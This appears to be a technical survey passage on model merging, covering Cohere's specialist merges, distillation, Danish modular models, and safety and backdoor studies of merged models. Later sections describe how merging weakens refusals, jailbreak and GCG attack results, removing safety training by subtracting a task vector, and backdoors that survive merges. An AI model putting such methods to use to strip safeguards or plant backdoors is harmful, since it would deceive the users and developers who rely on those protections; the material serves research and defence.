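The 1.8% figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because it comes from measures that Cohere tracked while choosing the merge. It is also a share of the specialist's whole score, which makes the loss look smaller than a share of its improvement would. If the starting model scored 75 on a test and the specialist 80, a merged model scoring 1.8% below the specialist would keep only 71% of the improvement. The figure also leaves out earlier versions of the specialists that merged badly, since Cohere adjusted them until they merged well.

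Cohere's merging results do not include a comparison with a single model trained on all six datasets, which would settle the value of merging. Cohere's case for merging is partly organisational, because some subjects had far more data than others and the company judged that combining everything in one dataset and training plan would have been difficult. That is a good reason for a large company to merge models, but it does not establish that the merged model is better than one trained on all the data together.

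The released model was also trained further after merging. A small amount of fine-tuning, at a learning rate 10 to 20 times lower than before, brought many scores up to the specialists' level or above it. Polishing then substantially improved its results in human evaluations. People preferred a merged checkpoint from before polishing to OpenAI's GPT-4o 43.2% of the time on general requests, 41.4% on reasoning and 30.0% on code, with ties counted as half. They preferred the final model 50.4%, 51.4% and 46.8% of the time, respectively. Some of this gain may have come from repairing damage done by merging, and some from training on human preferences, which would probably have improved a jointly trained model as well.

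### Stable and unstable merges

Cohere found merging very stable at this size. Large changes to the weights *w* changed performance in a subject by only 2% to 3%, and very few candidate merges failed badly at anything. By contrast, Lee and colleagues found that performance collapsed when they averaged public mathematics and code specialists.

Model size may contribute, but the specialists were also trained very differently. Cohere started all of its specialists from the same instruction-following model, shared some data between them, and in some cases penalised divergence from the pretrained model's weights. Alibaba, which trained the public code specialist, continued pretraining on large amounts of code and had no need to keep the result compatible with a mathematics model. If large weight changes cause collapse, as Lee and colleagues' results suggest, much of Cohere's success would be due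 to precautions that someone who downloads finished specialists cannot take.

### Averaging one training run

Developers also use the word "merging" for averages that do not combine different skills. *Command A* distinguishes three of these from the merging of specialists:

- averaging checkpoints from different points in one training run, to smooth out the randomness of training
- averaging the final checkpoints of several runs that differ only in their random seed
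- averaging a specialist with the model it came from, to recover abilities that it lost

The first two can help if each checkpoint equals the same good solution plus random noise, because averaging then reduces the noise. The variance formula that Wang and colleagues applied to specialists fits checkpoints better, because checkpoints are all attempts at the same task and averaging is meant to remove their differences. Consecutive checkpoints resemble each other, so their noise may be highly correlated, which would make the benefit small.

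Cohere used the third kind mainly to restore performance on long documents. Its specialists generally trained on short texts and became worse at handling long ones, and averaging them with the original model recovered much of that ability. Cohere measured only the merging of specialists, so its results do not show how much any of these averages contributed.

A developer who writes only that a model "uses merging" could mean any of the four practices. Lee and colleagues call merging specialists common practice, "including in the training of production models", but they cite only Cohere for production models. Companies that keep their weights and methods secret may merge models without saying so, and developers who tried merging and gave it up have little reason to report it. We therefore cannot estimate from technical reports how common merging is or how often it fails.

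### Distilling specialists instead

Some developers train specialists in the same way but then use them as teachers. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model distilled from five specialists, which cover software engineering, general tool use, terminal use, web coding and general knowledge. The model's developers chose distillation over merging because, they argue, averaging weights can disrupt structures that each specialist depends on, which often leads to a "see-saw effect" where improving one subject makes another worse.

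Their alternative is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers. Each task has a known subject, and the teacher specializing in that subject computes its own probabilities at every token position in the student's answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

At each position, the loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

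loss = Σ *s*(*v*) log[*s*(*v*)/*t*(*v*)]

where *s*(*v*) and *t*(*v*) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token *v*. If the student gives a token 10% and the teacher gives it 1%, that token adds 0.23 to the loss. With the probabilities reversed, the token's contribution is slightly negative, at −0.02. The loss therefore mainly punishes the student for favouring tokens that the teacher thinks unlikely, and the student concentrates on answers about which the teacher is confident.

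Learning from its own answers also exposes the student model to its own mistakes. A student that trains only on its teachers' text is not trained to continue from a bad first step, which it will have to do in use.

Distillation can work with specialists whose weights have diverged too far to average. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), which studies such specialists, cites reports from DeepSeek and NVIDIA, among others, that use multi-teacher distillation to combine specialists. It describes the gains from merging language models as less reliable, citing Hitit and colleagues. But they merged random public checkpoints, so their small gains are a poor guide to what a company could achieve with specialists designed to be merged. Cohere's experience suggests that a company can limit the see-saw effect, at least when it controls how the specialists are trained.

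Developers can also combine merging and distillation. *Branch and Consolidate* merges the specialists and starts the student from the merged weights before distilling, because the merged model's outputs already overlap more with the teachers'. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) notes that specialists from one base model share an architecture and a vocabulary, so developers can either merge them or use them as token-level teachers. Its five specialists in image and text tasks all come from one Qwen model with 30 billion weights.

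Distillation can make a student model forget. *Branch and Consolidate* reports that NVIDIA addressed this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by adding an earlier checkpoint of the student as a teacher for subjects that no specialist covered. Distillation also needs suitable tasks for every subject, and it takes far more compute than averaging weights because both student and teacher must run throughout training. Merging is still attractive when a developer wants to rebalance skills quickly, since changing the merging coefficients requires no training.

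### Merged models on a public leaderboard

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, now closed, ranked open models by their average score on a set of benchmarks. Merging let people without much computing power enter. Song and Zheng write that merged models reached top positions, and that combining models well can produce abilities beyond those of the individual fine-tuned models. One of the two works they cite for this is Wortsman and colleagues' *Model soups*, which mostly tested image classifiers. A high rank is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. For example, Yu and colleagues' leading model scored only 0.2 points higher than one of the models merged to make it.

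A lead that small could easily come from selection. Suppose 100 merges are equally good and each average score has a random error of 0.3 points. The top score will be about 0.75 points too high, on average. Merges with the same parents are not independent, which reduces the effect, but people could increase it by testing many merges privately and submitting only the best.

Another problem is contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training and may have memorised the answers. Averaging can preserve memorised answers just as it preserves useful skills, and choosing parent models by their benchmark scores favours contaminated ones. Someone who builds on an existing merge could then inherit the advantage without knowing its source. This mechanism is plausible, but showing how often it happened would require the training data of every ancestor model, or tests on new questions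 that none of the models could have seen.

### The Danish project and smaller modules

Danish Foundation Models is a public project that aims to make separately trained modules useful beyond a single laboratory. The universities of Copenhagen, Aarhus and Southern Denmark and the Alexandra Institute share the grant of 30.7 million kroner, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Ministry of Digital Affairs grants a total of 30.7 Million*. The project runs from 2024 to 2027, according to the university's *Danish Foundation Models*. Ordbogen, a Danish company, contributes researchers. A separate consortium led by the Alexandra Institute, IBM and the business association Dansk Erhverv provides Danish data and possible uses, according to DLA Piper, a member law firm.

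Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes FlexOlmo as the starting point for the project's modular design. Hospitals, public bodies and companies in Denmark hold text they cannot share, so an obvious approach is to train a module for each of them on their own premises. But a full-size FlexOlmo module adds 4.3 billion weights, and a system with many of them would not fit on the project partners' computers.

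Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexMoRE*, replaced most of the full-size modules with smaller ones. They subtracted the public module's weights from a specialist module's and kept only the strongest directions of the difference:

W(small module) = W(public) + [the *r* strongest directions of W(specialist) − W(public)]

The system stores one full public module and, as with LoRA, a low-rank addition for each specialist. The rank can differ between modules. An addition has 93 million weights at rank 64 and almost 3 billion at rank 2,048. Any higher rank in the tests would have taken more space than the original module.

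Pirchert and colleagues did not train any new modules. They compressed the six specialist modules that Ai2 had released, kept FlexOlmo's router design, and averaged scores over six groups of tests:

| Active modules | FlexOlmo, full-size | FlexMoRE, same rank for all | FlexMoRE, separate ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44.7 | 45.8 | 47.1 |
| 4 | 45.5 | 45.6 | 47.2 |
| 7 | 41.3 | 43.9 | 47.1 |

The version with separate ranks has 10.75 billion weights, compared with 33.27 billion for FlexOlmo. At two bytes per weight, it needs about 22 GB of memory instead of 67 GB. The mathematics module accounts for 86% of the weights added to the public model.

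The last figure in the table is doubtful. The published scores with seven active modules are identical to those with four on five of the six groups, though the scores of the other FlexMoRE versions changed on every group. This is probably a copying error, so the reported 14% improvement over FlexOlmo with seven active modules is unreliable.

The comparison with four active modules is better supported. Pirchert and colleagues chose the ranks using a group of nine multiple-choice tests that also counts towards the average, which could have favoured FlexMoRE. But without that group, its lead falls only from 1.7 to 1.6 points.

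It is less clear why the smaller modules did better. The full-size Reddit module scored 42.2 when paired with the public module, while a rank-512 version scored 45.2. The news module did best on the multiple-choice tests at rank 1, which keeps almost nothing the specialist had learned. Compression moves a module back towards the public one, so it may help on general tests by removing damage from specialisation. The six groups leave out the separate mathematics, code and writing tests on which Shi and colleagues' specialists had gained most. Ai2's statement that FlexMoRE can shrink the model "without losing capability" therefore goes beyond the evidence. Even at the highest useful rank, the mathematics module dropped from 45.9 to 42.9 on a set of difficult reasoning problems.

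The Danish project has trained several models of its own, each as a single model. For *Dynaword* (2025), researchers trained models with a billion weights on an openly licensed Danish collection, some from random weights and others from Google's Gemma 3 1B. Lundgreen (2026), in *Denmark takes the lead in the race for small language models*, describes Mimir as the project's strongest model so far. Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mimir* that they trained its 1.78 billion weights from scratch on 161 datasets combined. Training the first version took just under three weeks on eight graphics processors.

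DBC and the encyclopedia Lex.dk supplied texts for Mimir that the project may not publish. The researchers turned these texts into exercises, such as summarising a book description, and trained on the exercises. The owners handed over their data under an agreement rather than training modules themselves. University of Southern Denmark's *Danish language model project enters a new phase* describes the same arrangement for libraries and media organisations, whose data the researchers store and use on a secure national computing platform. For owners who can accept such an agreement, central training is simpler than a modular system.

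The modular system is still a plan. Ai2's stated goal is to let users download only the languages and subjects they need and run the combination on their own computers. Pirchert and colleagues suggest one full-size module per language and a small one per subject. Neither FlexMoRE nor Mimir contains a module that a Danish hospital or public body trained on its own confidential data. Such an organization would benefit most from training a small module directly, because compressing a full-size module saves memory but still requires training the full-size module first. FlexMoRE's design allows direct training, but Pirchert and colleagues have not yet tested this.

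## Safety tests of merges made in good faith

Someone who merges a chat model with a mathematics specialist usually wants better mathematics and assumes that the result will still refuse to help build a chemical weapon. Skill benchmarks do not test that assumption. Developers teach a model to refuse through further training, so refusal depends on weights that merging changes, and a merge could weaken it even if nobody meant any harm.

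### One bad ingredient

Hammoud and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2024 with *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*. According to *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026), Hammoud's team found that merging specialists into a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests made it less safe. They tested the merged model on a fixed set of harmful requests and used Llama Guard, a Meta model that labels text as safe or unsafe, to classify the answers. As a remedy, they generated artificial examples of safe behaviour and used them to optimise the merge. This optimisation has to be repeated for every new combination of models.

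The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", suggests that at least one specialist was unsafe before the merge. A merged model may comply with harmful requests because it inherited that behaviour from one specialist. But even if every specialist refuses reliably, the merged model may lose those refusals when the specialists' weight changes interfere. Testing each specialist beforehand would catch the first problem but not the second.

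### 120 merges with one specialist each

Ma and colleagues built a benchmark, SkillSafe-Bench, to test merges systematically. They merged each of three chat models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) with either a mathematics specialist or a public "uncensored" model, altered so that it stops refusing requests. They used four merging methods and five merge coefficients, which gives 3 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 120 merges. The added model is harmless only in the 60 merges that use the mathematics specialist.

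Their first measure was a static test, which put each of 400 requests to the model once in fixed wording. The requests came from HarmBench, a public collection that covers subjects such as cybercrime, weapons, harassment and copyright. The table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of requests with which the model complied, for merges by task arithmetic.

| | Base model | Coefficient 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
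|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen + mathematics | 19.5 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen + uncensored | 19.5 | 26.8 | 46.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama + mathematics | 17.0 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Llama + uncensored | 17.0 | 18.2 | 30.7 | 53.0 |
| Mistral + mathematics | 48.3 | 51.5 | 65.0 | 65.2 |
| Mistral + uncensored | 48.3 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 65.2 |

All 40 mathematics merges on Qwen and Llama complied less often than the base model, and all 20 on Mistral complied more often. At a coefficient of 0.6, the mathematics specialist damaged Mistral more than the uncensored model did.

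The improvement on Qwen and Llama is largely an artefact of the scoring, so learning mathematics did not make the models much safer. Most of the improvement came from copyright requests, such as those for the text of a protected work. Under HarmBench's own rule, an answer to such a request is harmful only if it closely reproduces the original. Ma and colleagues instead used the same two AI judges as for the other requests. The judges rated 21% of the rechecked copyright answers as harmful, but none were harmful under HarmBench's rule.

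Ma and colleagues also found that the choice of merging method made little difference, at most 3.5 percentage points. But each merge added only one specialist to the base model, so a weighted average was the same calculation as task arithmetic, and TIES had no conflicting signs to resolve. The 120 merges therefore do not test whether two specialists that each refuse reliably would interfere with each other.

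The results show that Mistral's losses began with fine-tuning, which weakened the mathematics specialist's refusals before any merging. With one specialist and a coefficient of 1, task arithmetic returns the specialist itself, so the 65.2% compliance rate at that setting is the specialist's own. Merging passed on most of this damage even at a moderate coefficient of 0.4, where the merged model complied with 62.0% of the requests, about four fifths of the way from the base model's rate to the specialist's.

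A specialist trained on a harmless subject can thus still refuse harmful requests less often. Morrison and colleagues found the same while developing the specialists for BAR, their system of separately trained modules joined by a router. On HarmBench, where they give safer models higher scores, the original model scored 52.8 and a specialist fine-tuned only on mathematics scored 32.2. When they mixed general chat examples into the specialist's training, it scored 66.6. In another of Ma and colleagues' tests, the success rate of attacks on Qwen rose from 20% to 28%, or about 30 more of the 400 requests, after they merged in a specialist trained on ordinary instructions.

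### Requests that change with the model

A model that refuses a plain request may comply with the same request in another form. Ma and colleagues therefore added adaptive tests, in which the tester changes the requests in response to the model. One of these, GCG, is an automated search with a fixed budget, which they ran on 50 randomly chosen HarmBench requests.

They also tried each of the 50 requests in six publicly known forms and judged the answer that seemed to contain the least refusal. They generally group this with the adaptive tests, though they note that the forms are fixed and not tuned to the model. Qwen's mathematics merges, which had looked safe in the static test, complied with 66% to 76% of the requests. Llama's complied with 22% to 24%, a difference that the static test had not shown.

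The next table adds three base models to the comparison. Each cell gives the attack success rate in per cent for the base model, then for its mathematics merge at a coefficient of 0.6.

| | Static test, 400 requests | Six known forms, 50 requests | GCG, 50 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 → 10 | 76 → 70 | 48 → 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 → 8 | not given → 22–24 | 22 → 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 48 → 65 | – | 50 → 54 |
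| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 → 14 | 54 → 70 | 20 → 10 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 → 14 | 16 → 14 | 28 → 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 → 2 | 64 → 60 | 0 → 4 |

Gemma was the safest of the six models in the static test, yet it complied with well over half of the requests in the second test. Ma and colleagues conclude that static safety does not predict robustness to attack. That is right for models that pass the static test, but a bad static result is still informative, since Mistral failed the static test and also did badly under GCG.

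They had planned to report a general gap between static and adaptive results only if it averaged more than 15 points and its confidence interval excluded 10. The gap was about 20 points on Qwen2.5-7B, 3 on Llama and 1 on Mistral, and they acknowledge that this did not meet the condition. They instead draw a weaker conclusion that needs only a few clear counterexamples, which are in the table.

The adaptive tests also give conflicting results. Gemma would rank as the safest model under GCG and Phi as one of the weaker ones, but the six known forms reverse that order. A developer who ran only one of these tests could easily draw the wrong conclusion. An adaptive test is not always needed to find the weakness. On the Qwen2.5-7B merge, one of the six forms alone succeeded 74% of the time, slightly more than the 70% for the selected answers, so a static test with better-chosen wording would have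 exposed this merge.

With 50 requests, each answer counts for two percentage points. The 95% interval for the Qwen2.5-7B merge under GCG runs from 17% to 42%, so small differences in the last two columns mean little. The judges add further error. An answer counted as harmful only if both Llama Guard and HarmBench's classifier classified it as harmful. Ma and colleagues compared this rule with their own labels for 100 answers, and the two agreed on 84, compared with about 53 expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (84 − 53)/(100 − 53) = 0.66, which is moderate. This is good enough to distinguish 70% from 14%, but not to interpret a change of a few points.

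### Weaknesses inherited from the base model

The difference between a merge's static and adaptive results shows how far a static test can mislead, but only a comparison with the base model under the same attack can show whether merging caused the weakness. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 76% of the reworded requests before any merging, and its mathematics merges did no worse. The same is true of Gemma. In these cases, the merge inherited a weakness that the static test had also missed in the base model.

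Qwen2.5-14B is a possible exception. After the merge, its rate in the second test rose from 54% to 70% (eight more requests out of 50), while its GCG rate fell from 20% to 10%. Differences of this size could be chance. The rise in its static rate from 8% to 14% is harder to attribute to chance because it is based on 400 requests. Ma and colleagues suggest that a base model with strong refusal training tolerates a harmless merge, but this model refused plain requests more reliably than Qwen2.5-7B or Llama and still got worse.

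Merging in a model that does not refuse can create a new weakness. Phi complied with 16% of the reworded requests on its own and 72% after a merge with an uncensored model. Someone may choose such a model unknowingly, because public models do not always have accurate labels.

### Merging back towards the pretrained model

Developers can also merge a chat model with the pretrained model it came from, which *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* recommends to reduce overconfidence. For Gemma-3-12B on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 before instruction training and 0.53 afterwards. A merge halfway between the two models had a gap of 0.27 and answered more questions correctly than either model.

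The pretrained model poses a risk because it has not had full safety training, so the researchers tested nine merges of Gemma-3-12B and nine of Qwen2.5-7B on two safety benchmarks. ToxiGen concerns hateful language, and a higher score is safer. WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, so a lower score is safer. The table shows some of the Gemma results, along with scores on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions.

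| Weight of the chat model | ToxiGen | WMDP | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 |
| 1 (chat model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 |

The paper's own results contradict its claim that any such merge is inherently at least as safe as the pretrained model. All nine Qwen merges scored below their pretrained model on ToxiGen, at 57.8 to 59.3 compared with 60.3, and all nine Gemma merges scored above theirs on WMDP. Each of the 18 merges was therefore less safe on at least one of the two tests. The differences are small, at most 2.6 points, and some may be noise, but averaging weights does not guarantee that a merge's scores will fall between those of its parents.

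A merge can be more dangerous than the pretrained model even if both are equally willing to help with something harmful, because the merge may be better able to carry out the request. Gemma's merge at 0.9 followed instructions almost as well as the chat model, while the pretrained model could barely follow them. The supporting argument, that a merge adds no new risk because the pretrained model is already public, overlooks this difference in ability.

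That merge also lost 28 of the 43 points that separated the two parents on ToxiGen, although the pretrained model had only a tenth of the weight. ToxiGen may exaggerate the loss. The pretrained Gemma model and the first three merges all scored exactly 43.2, which would be odd if the score tracked gradual changes in behaviour. These models may have been giving the same answer to almost every item. Neither benchmark measures refusal directly, so the sweep cannot show how quickly refusals disappear.

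The same kind of averaging can help preserve a specialist's safety when the model it was fine-tuned from was already safe. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) combines a chat model's weights from before and after fine-tuning on a new task, and reports that this reduces the loss of safety without extra safety data. SkillSafe-Bench's mathematics merges on Mistral suggest that this protection is limited, since a merge with a coefficient of 0.2 stayed close to the base model's safety but one with 0.6 was no safer than the specialist.

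### Merging methods designed for safety

Other methods try to protect refusal more selectively. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) interpolates between two task vectors, one from a medical or financial specialist model and one from a general chat model. The merged models scored about as well on safety benchmarks as a strongly safety-trained model and kept their specialist knowledge. The researchers left safety tests specific to medicine and finance for later, which matters because a medical model can refuse every request in a general benchmark and still give dangerous advice about a drug.

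SafeMERGE works layer by layer. Song and Zheng describe it as selective merging that preserves a fine-tuned model's safety training. In the version that Ma and colleagues tested, the method discards a layer's whole update if too much of it points in directions associated with refusal. Their own method, SubSafe-Merge, removes only the part of the update that lies in those directions:

θ(merged) = θ₀ + λ(τ − the part of τ in the safety directions)

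Suppose the task vector for two weights is (3, 4) and the safety direction is the first weight. The overlap is the share of the vector's squared length in that direction, 3²/(3² + 4²) = 0.36. SubSafe-Merge removes that part, leaving (0, 4). To find the real safety directions, Ma and colleagues subtracted a public uncensored version of the chat model from the original. Task vectors for mathematics, code, medicine, finance and law had overlaps of about 0.001, compared with 0.99 for the uncensored model's task vector.

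On Qwen2.5-7B, SubSafe-Merge reduced the static attack success rate of the uncensored merge from 46% to 18%, slightly below the base model's rate, without lowering its mathematics score. SafeMERGE did about as well. The models produced by both methods still complied with about 75% of the reworded requests, as did the base model, because removing the damage done by a specialist cannot repair a weakness that the base model already had.

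The good static result also comes from an easy case, because the uncensored ingredient had been made with the same recipe as the model used to find the safety directions. Ma and colleagues then tried a model uncensored by ordinary fine-tuning. Its overlap was only 0.001, as low as that of a mathematics specialist, yet it complied with 63% of the static requests. Merging it into Qwen gave a compliance rate of 47%, and SubSafe-Merge lowered this only to 45%. Of six public uncensored models, five had compliance rates between 42% and 68%, but only one of them had an overlap near 1. Testing an ingredient directly with a few hundred requests is a better check than measuring its overlap.

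*AlignMerge* (2025) uses Fisher information, the estimate of each weight's importance used in Fisher merging, to constrain how a merge changes a model's safety behaviour. It sets a budget for how much a chosen measure of alignment may worsen. The evaluation compares merged models with a safety specialist on that same measure and on scores from toxicity and refusal classifiers and AI judges. A method tends to do well on the quantity it constrains, so the separate classifiers are stronger evidence. In the paper's examples, the merged models also avoid some of the safety specialist's excesses, such as refusing to discuss protests at all.

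Ma and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly evaluated safety-aware merging with static tests on a few models and skills. Even a method that passes all of those tests may leave the merged model as easy to manipulate as before. A convincing evaluation would run the same adaptive tests on the base model, each specialist and the merged model. It would also need to include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful ones.

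Song and Zheng warn that someone could also remove a chat model's safety training by subtracting the task vector for that training.

### A separate module for safety

BAR keeps safety training in a module of its own. Before Morrison and colleagues added this module, the combined model had modules for mathematics, code and tool use and scored 74.9 on safety. The safety module raised the score to 94.0. It averages five tests, and higher is better on all of them:

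| | Without the safety module | With it |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 62.8 | 90.0 |
| TrustLLM | 63.3 | 96.0 |
| WildGuard | 77.6 | 98.9 |
| Do Anything Now | 72.0 | 97.0 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests | 98.8 | 88.0 |

The model got worse on the last test, which checks that it answers harmless requests. Its failure rate rose from about 1 in 80 to about 1 in 8. Averaging this result with the others hides the decline, which matters because a user with an innocent question about medicines or computer security might now get a refusal.

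Averaging weights preserved much less of the safety training. Morrison and colleagues also averaged complete specialists for the same four subjects, leaving out the mid-training stage that had caused another average to collapse. The result scored 78.5 on safety, although one of the four was a safety specialist. The other three probably diluted that specialist's refusals. A router avoids this dilution by keeping the safety module intact, but it has to give that module enough influence when it is needed.

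BAR normally runs all five modules, so the router cannot skip the safety module, but it can give that module's output very little weight. The model might then behave roughly as it did without the module, scoring in the low 60s on HarmBench. This estimate is uncertain because the researchers retrained the router after adding the module, and some shared layers also changed.

In one of their experiments, which allowed only one active module per token, the safety score was still 86.5, although performance in mathematics and code collapsed. The router must therefore have routed most of the harmful requests safely. But all five safety tests use fixed requests, and an adaptive tester could look for wording that makes the router treat a harmful request as a programming task.

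Experiments on other mixture-of-experts models suggest that this concern is realistic. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that training a whole mixture of experts to refuse harmful requests could make the model look safer by sending those requests to modules that already refused them, leaving other modules as unsafe as before. When Liang and colleagues restored the original routing, the safety gains collapsed. BAR has a similar division by design, since its code module did not receive the specialised safety training.

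Liang and colleagues' remedy starts by finding the modules that are unusually active when an attack succeeds. For each module, they calculate

difference = share of successful attacks that activate it − share of refused requests that activate it

With the routing fixed, they first teach refusal to the modules that show large differences. They then train the router to treat disguised requests like plain ones. They report near-perfect results against single-message attacks, and the model also held up against an adaptive attack designed with knowledge of the method. None of the three mixtures of experts they tested had been assembled from separately trained specialists. The measure would need changing for BAR, because its five modules are always active and every difference is therefore zero. Comparing how much weight the router gives each module might work instead.

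Training every module to refuse would make BAR less dependent on its router, but would lose some of the convenience of a separate safety module. Anyone with the weights can delete a module, and an owner who contributes a new one may have no safety data. Contributors who deliberately supply harmful modules are a different problem and call for security tests.

### Behaviour other than refusal

Refusal is easy to test because each request has an expected response, but other kinds of unsafe behaviour are harder to measure. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) considers merging for helpfulness and honesty as well as harmlessness, which is closer to what people want from a chat model. However, a model that answers factual questions truthfully may still hide a mistake when admitting it would count against the model. SkillSafe-Bench, the sweep between pretrained and chat models, and BAR's safety evaluation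 do not test for this kind of deception.

They also do not test whether narrow training in one specialist leads to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects after a merge. Averaging might dilute this tendency, as it dilutes skills, or it might survive at low coefficients, as the weakened refusals did on Mistral. Researchers could find out by merging a specialist known to misbehave outside its subject, using several coefficients, and giving each merge, the specialist and the base model the same unrelated tasks. At least one merge would need to include two or more specialists to show whether the others suppress the behaviour or make it worse.

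## Security and privacy tests with untrusted contributors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a model's input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare word or a small patch in an image. A contributor could therefore offer a specialist that does well on benchmarks and safety tests but contains a backdoor that lets them control what the merged model does. Contributors also face a risk, because anyone who receives a specialist's weights may try to recover the private text it was trained on.

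Studies of the first threat usually assume that the attacker has limited knowledge. In *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025), the attacker trains and publishes one specialist, and knows the base model but not the other specialists, the merging method or the coefficients. The defender carries out the merge and chooses the method and coefficients, but has no access to the specialists' training data and doesn't know whether any specialist is contaminated.

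### Why averaging should dilute a backdoor

Pawlak and colleagues treat a backdoor as a kind of task vector. If two specialists learn the same task and only one is contaminated, the backdoor vector is the difference between their weights:

b = θ(contaminated) − θ(clean)

Suppose task arithmetic merges several specialists with a coefficient of λ. Replacing the clean specialist with the contaminated one gives

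θ(contaminated merge) = θ(clean merge) + λb

With ten specialists and λ = 0.1, the merge includes only a tenth of the backdoor vector. Averaging should weaken the backdoor much more than the skills, because specialists in the same task reinforce each other's skills, while only one of them contributes the backdoor.

Arora, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Here's a Free Lunch* with BERT models that classify the sentiment of film reviews. They contaminated five models, each with a different kind of trigger. The attack success rate here is the percentage of reviews with a trigger that receive the attacker's chosen label.

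| Models merged | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Label-linked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One contaminated model, unmerged | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.7 | 97.9 | 81.5 |
| The same model and one clean model | 59.3 | 34.7 | 38.5 | 66.1 | 58.0 |
| All five contaminated models | 17.3 | 4.0 | 20.6 | 37.2 | 48.6 |
| All five and one clean model | 12.7 | 3.9 | 19.2 | 32.0 | 47.5 |
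| One clean model, unmerged | 8.6 | 3.8 | 16.8 | 21.5 | 41.4 |

The clean model sometimes gives the attacker's label by mistake, so a defence cannot be expected to reduce the attack success rate to zero. Merging five contaminated models worked well because each had a different trigger, so when any one trigger appeared, the other four models behaved almost like clean ones. The attack would probably be harder to dilute if several attackers shared a trigger. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93%.

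Arora and colleagues found similar reductions with LoRA versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, although these models also classified text rather than writing it.

Merging with only one clean model diluted the backdoor less reliably. When the clean model was trained on a different set of film reviews, the rare-word trigger still worked 99.5% of the time. Adding two more clean models, trained on business and product reviews, reduced this to 13.1%. Training length also mattered. When a contaminated model trained for nine passes over its data was merged with a clean model trained for three, its backdoor still worked 67.3% of the time. Longer training may have made the backdoor vector too large for averaging with one clean model to dilute it enough.

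### Backdoors that survive merging

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used an attack called BadMerging to show that a backdoor can survive a merge even if the attacker controls only one model. Pawlak and colleagues later compared BadMerging with an ordinary backdoor. They merged one contaminated version of CLIP with nine clean ones, all fine-tuned on the same image task, using a merging coefficient of 0.1. They also developed a stronger version of each attack. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

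| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary backdoor, strengthened | 12.2 | 29.5 |
| BadMerging | 27.3 | 84.0 |
| BadMerging, strengthened | 97.2 | 99.99 |

Accuracy on normal images stayed within 0.1 points of an entirely clean merge, so a benchmark would not have revealed any of these attacks. Results varied considerably between runs. For the strengthened ordinary backdoor on CIFAR-100, the standard deviation was 10.5 points, almost as large as the average. The paper's claim that this backdoor "withstands the merging process" is therefore too strong for that dataset.

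BadMerging's trigger exploits a weakness in the base model. Every specialist inherits some of this weakness, so merging in clean specialists does little to reduce the backdoor's effect, and even a tenth of the backdoor vector can be enough for the attack to work. Clean specialists don't respond to an ordinary trigger, and its effect fades as more of them are added to the merge.

Pawlak and colleagues also found that triggers of the BadMerging type still worked in merges made only from clean models. Part of the 84% success rate may therefore not come from the contaminated specialist. Screening contributors cannot remove that part, because the weakness comes from the shared base model.

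### Defences that need not identify the suspect

A defender who knew which specialist was contaminated could leave it out. Otherwise, the simplest defence is to add clean models trained on the same task, but most merges combine specialists in different tasks. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, studied this harder case with six CLIP image specialists. They contaminated the two that classify satellite and aerial images. The attack success rate on those two tasks was 93% after plain averaging and 99% after TIES.

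The same paper also reports that backdoors can spread to tasks whose own specialists are clean. On SVHN, a set of house-number images, the attack success rate was 36% for the clean specialist and 73% for the model made by plain averaging. But the averaged model was also much less accurate at recognising the numbers, so some of the rise could come from ordinary mistakes. AdaMerging, which tunes the merge coefficients on unlabelled images, provides better evidence because its accuracy on SVHN was about 92.5% whether two or four of the six specialists were contaminated, while the attack success rate rose from 38% to 54%.

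The defence that Yang and colleagues propose, Defense-Aware Merging (DAM), looks for the weights that a backdoor is likely to use:

1. For each task, it finds a small change to the images that pushes the model towards wrong answers. This change stands in for the unknown trigger.
2. It identifies the weights that respond most strongly to the change.
3. It resets those weights to their values in the base model, while a second procedure limits ordinary interference between tasks.

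DAM needs unlabelled images from every task, but no information about the trigger or which specialist is contaminated. The next table compares average accuracy and attack success over all six tasks, in per cent.

| | Accuracy, two contaminated | Attack success, two contaminated | Accuracy, four contaminated | Attack success, four contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.5 | 53.8 | 71.9 | 68.9 |
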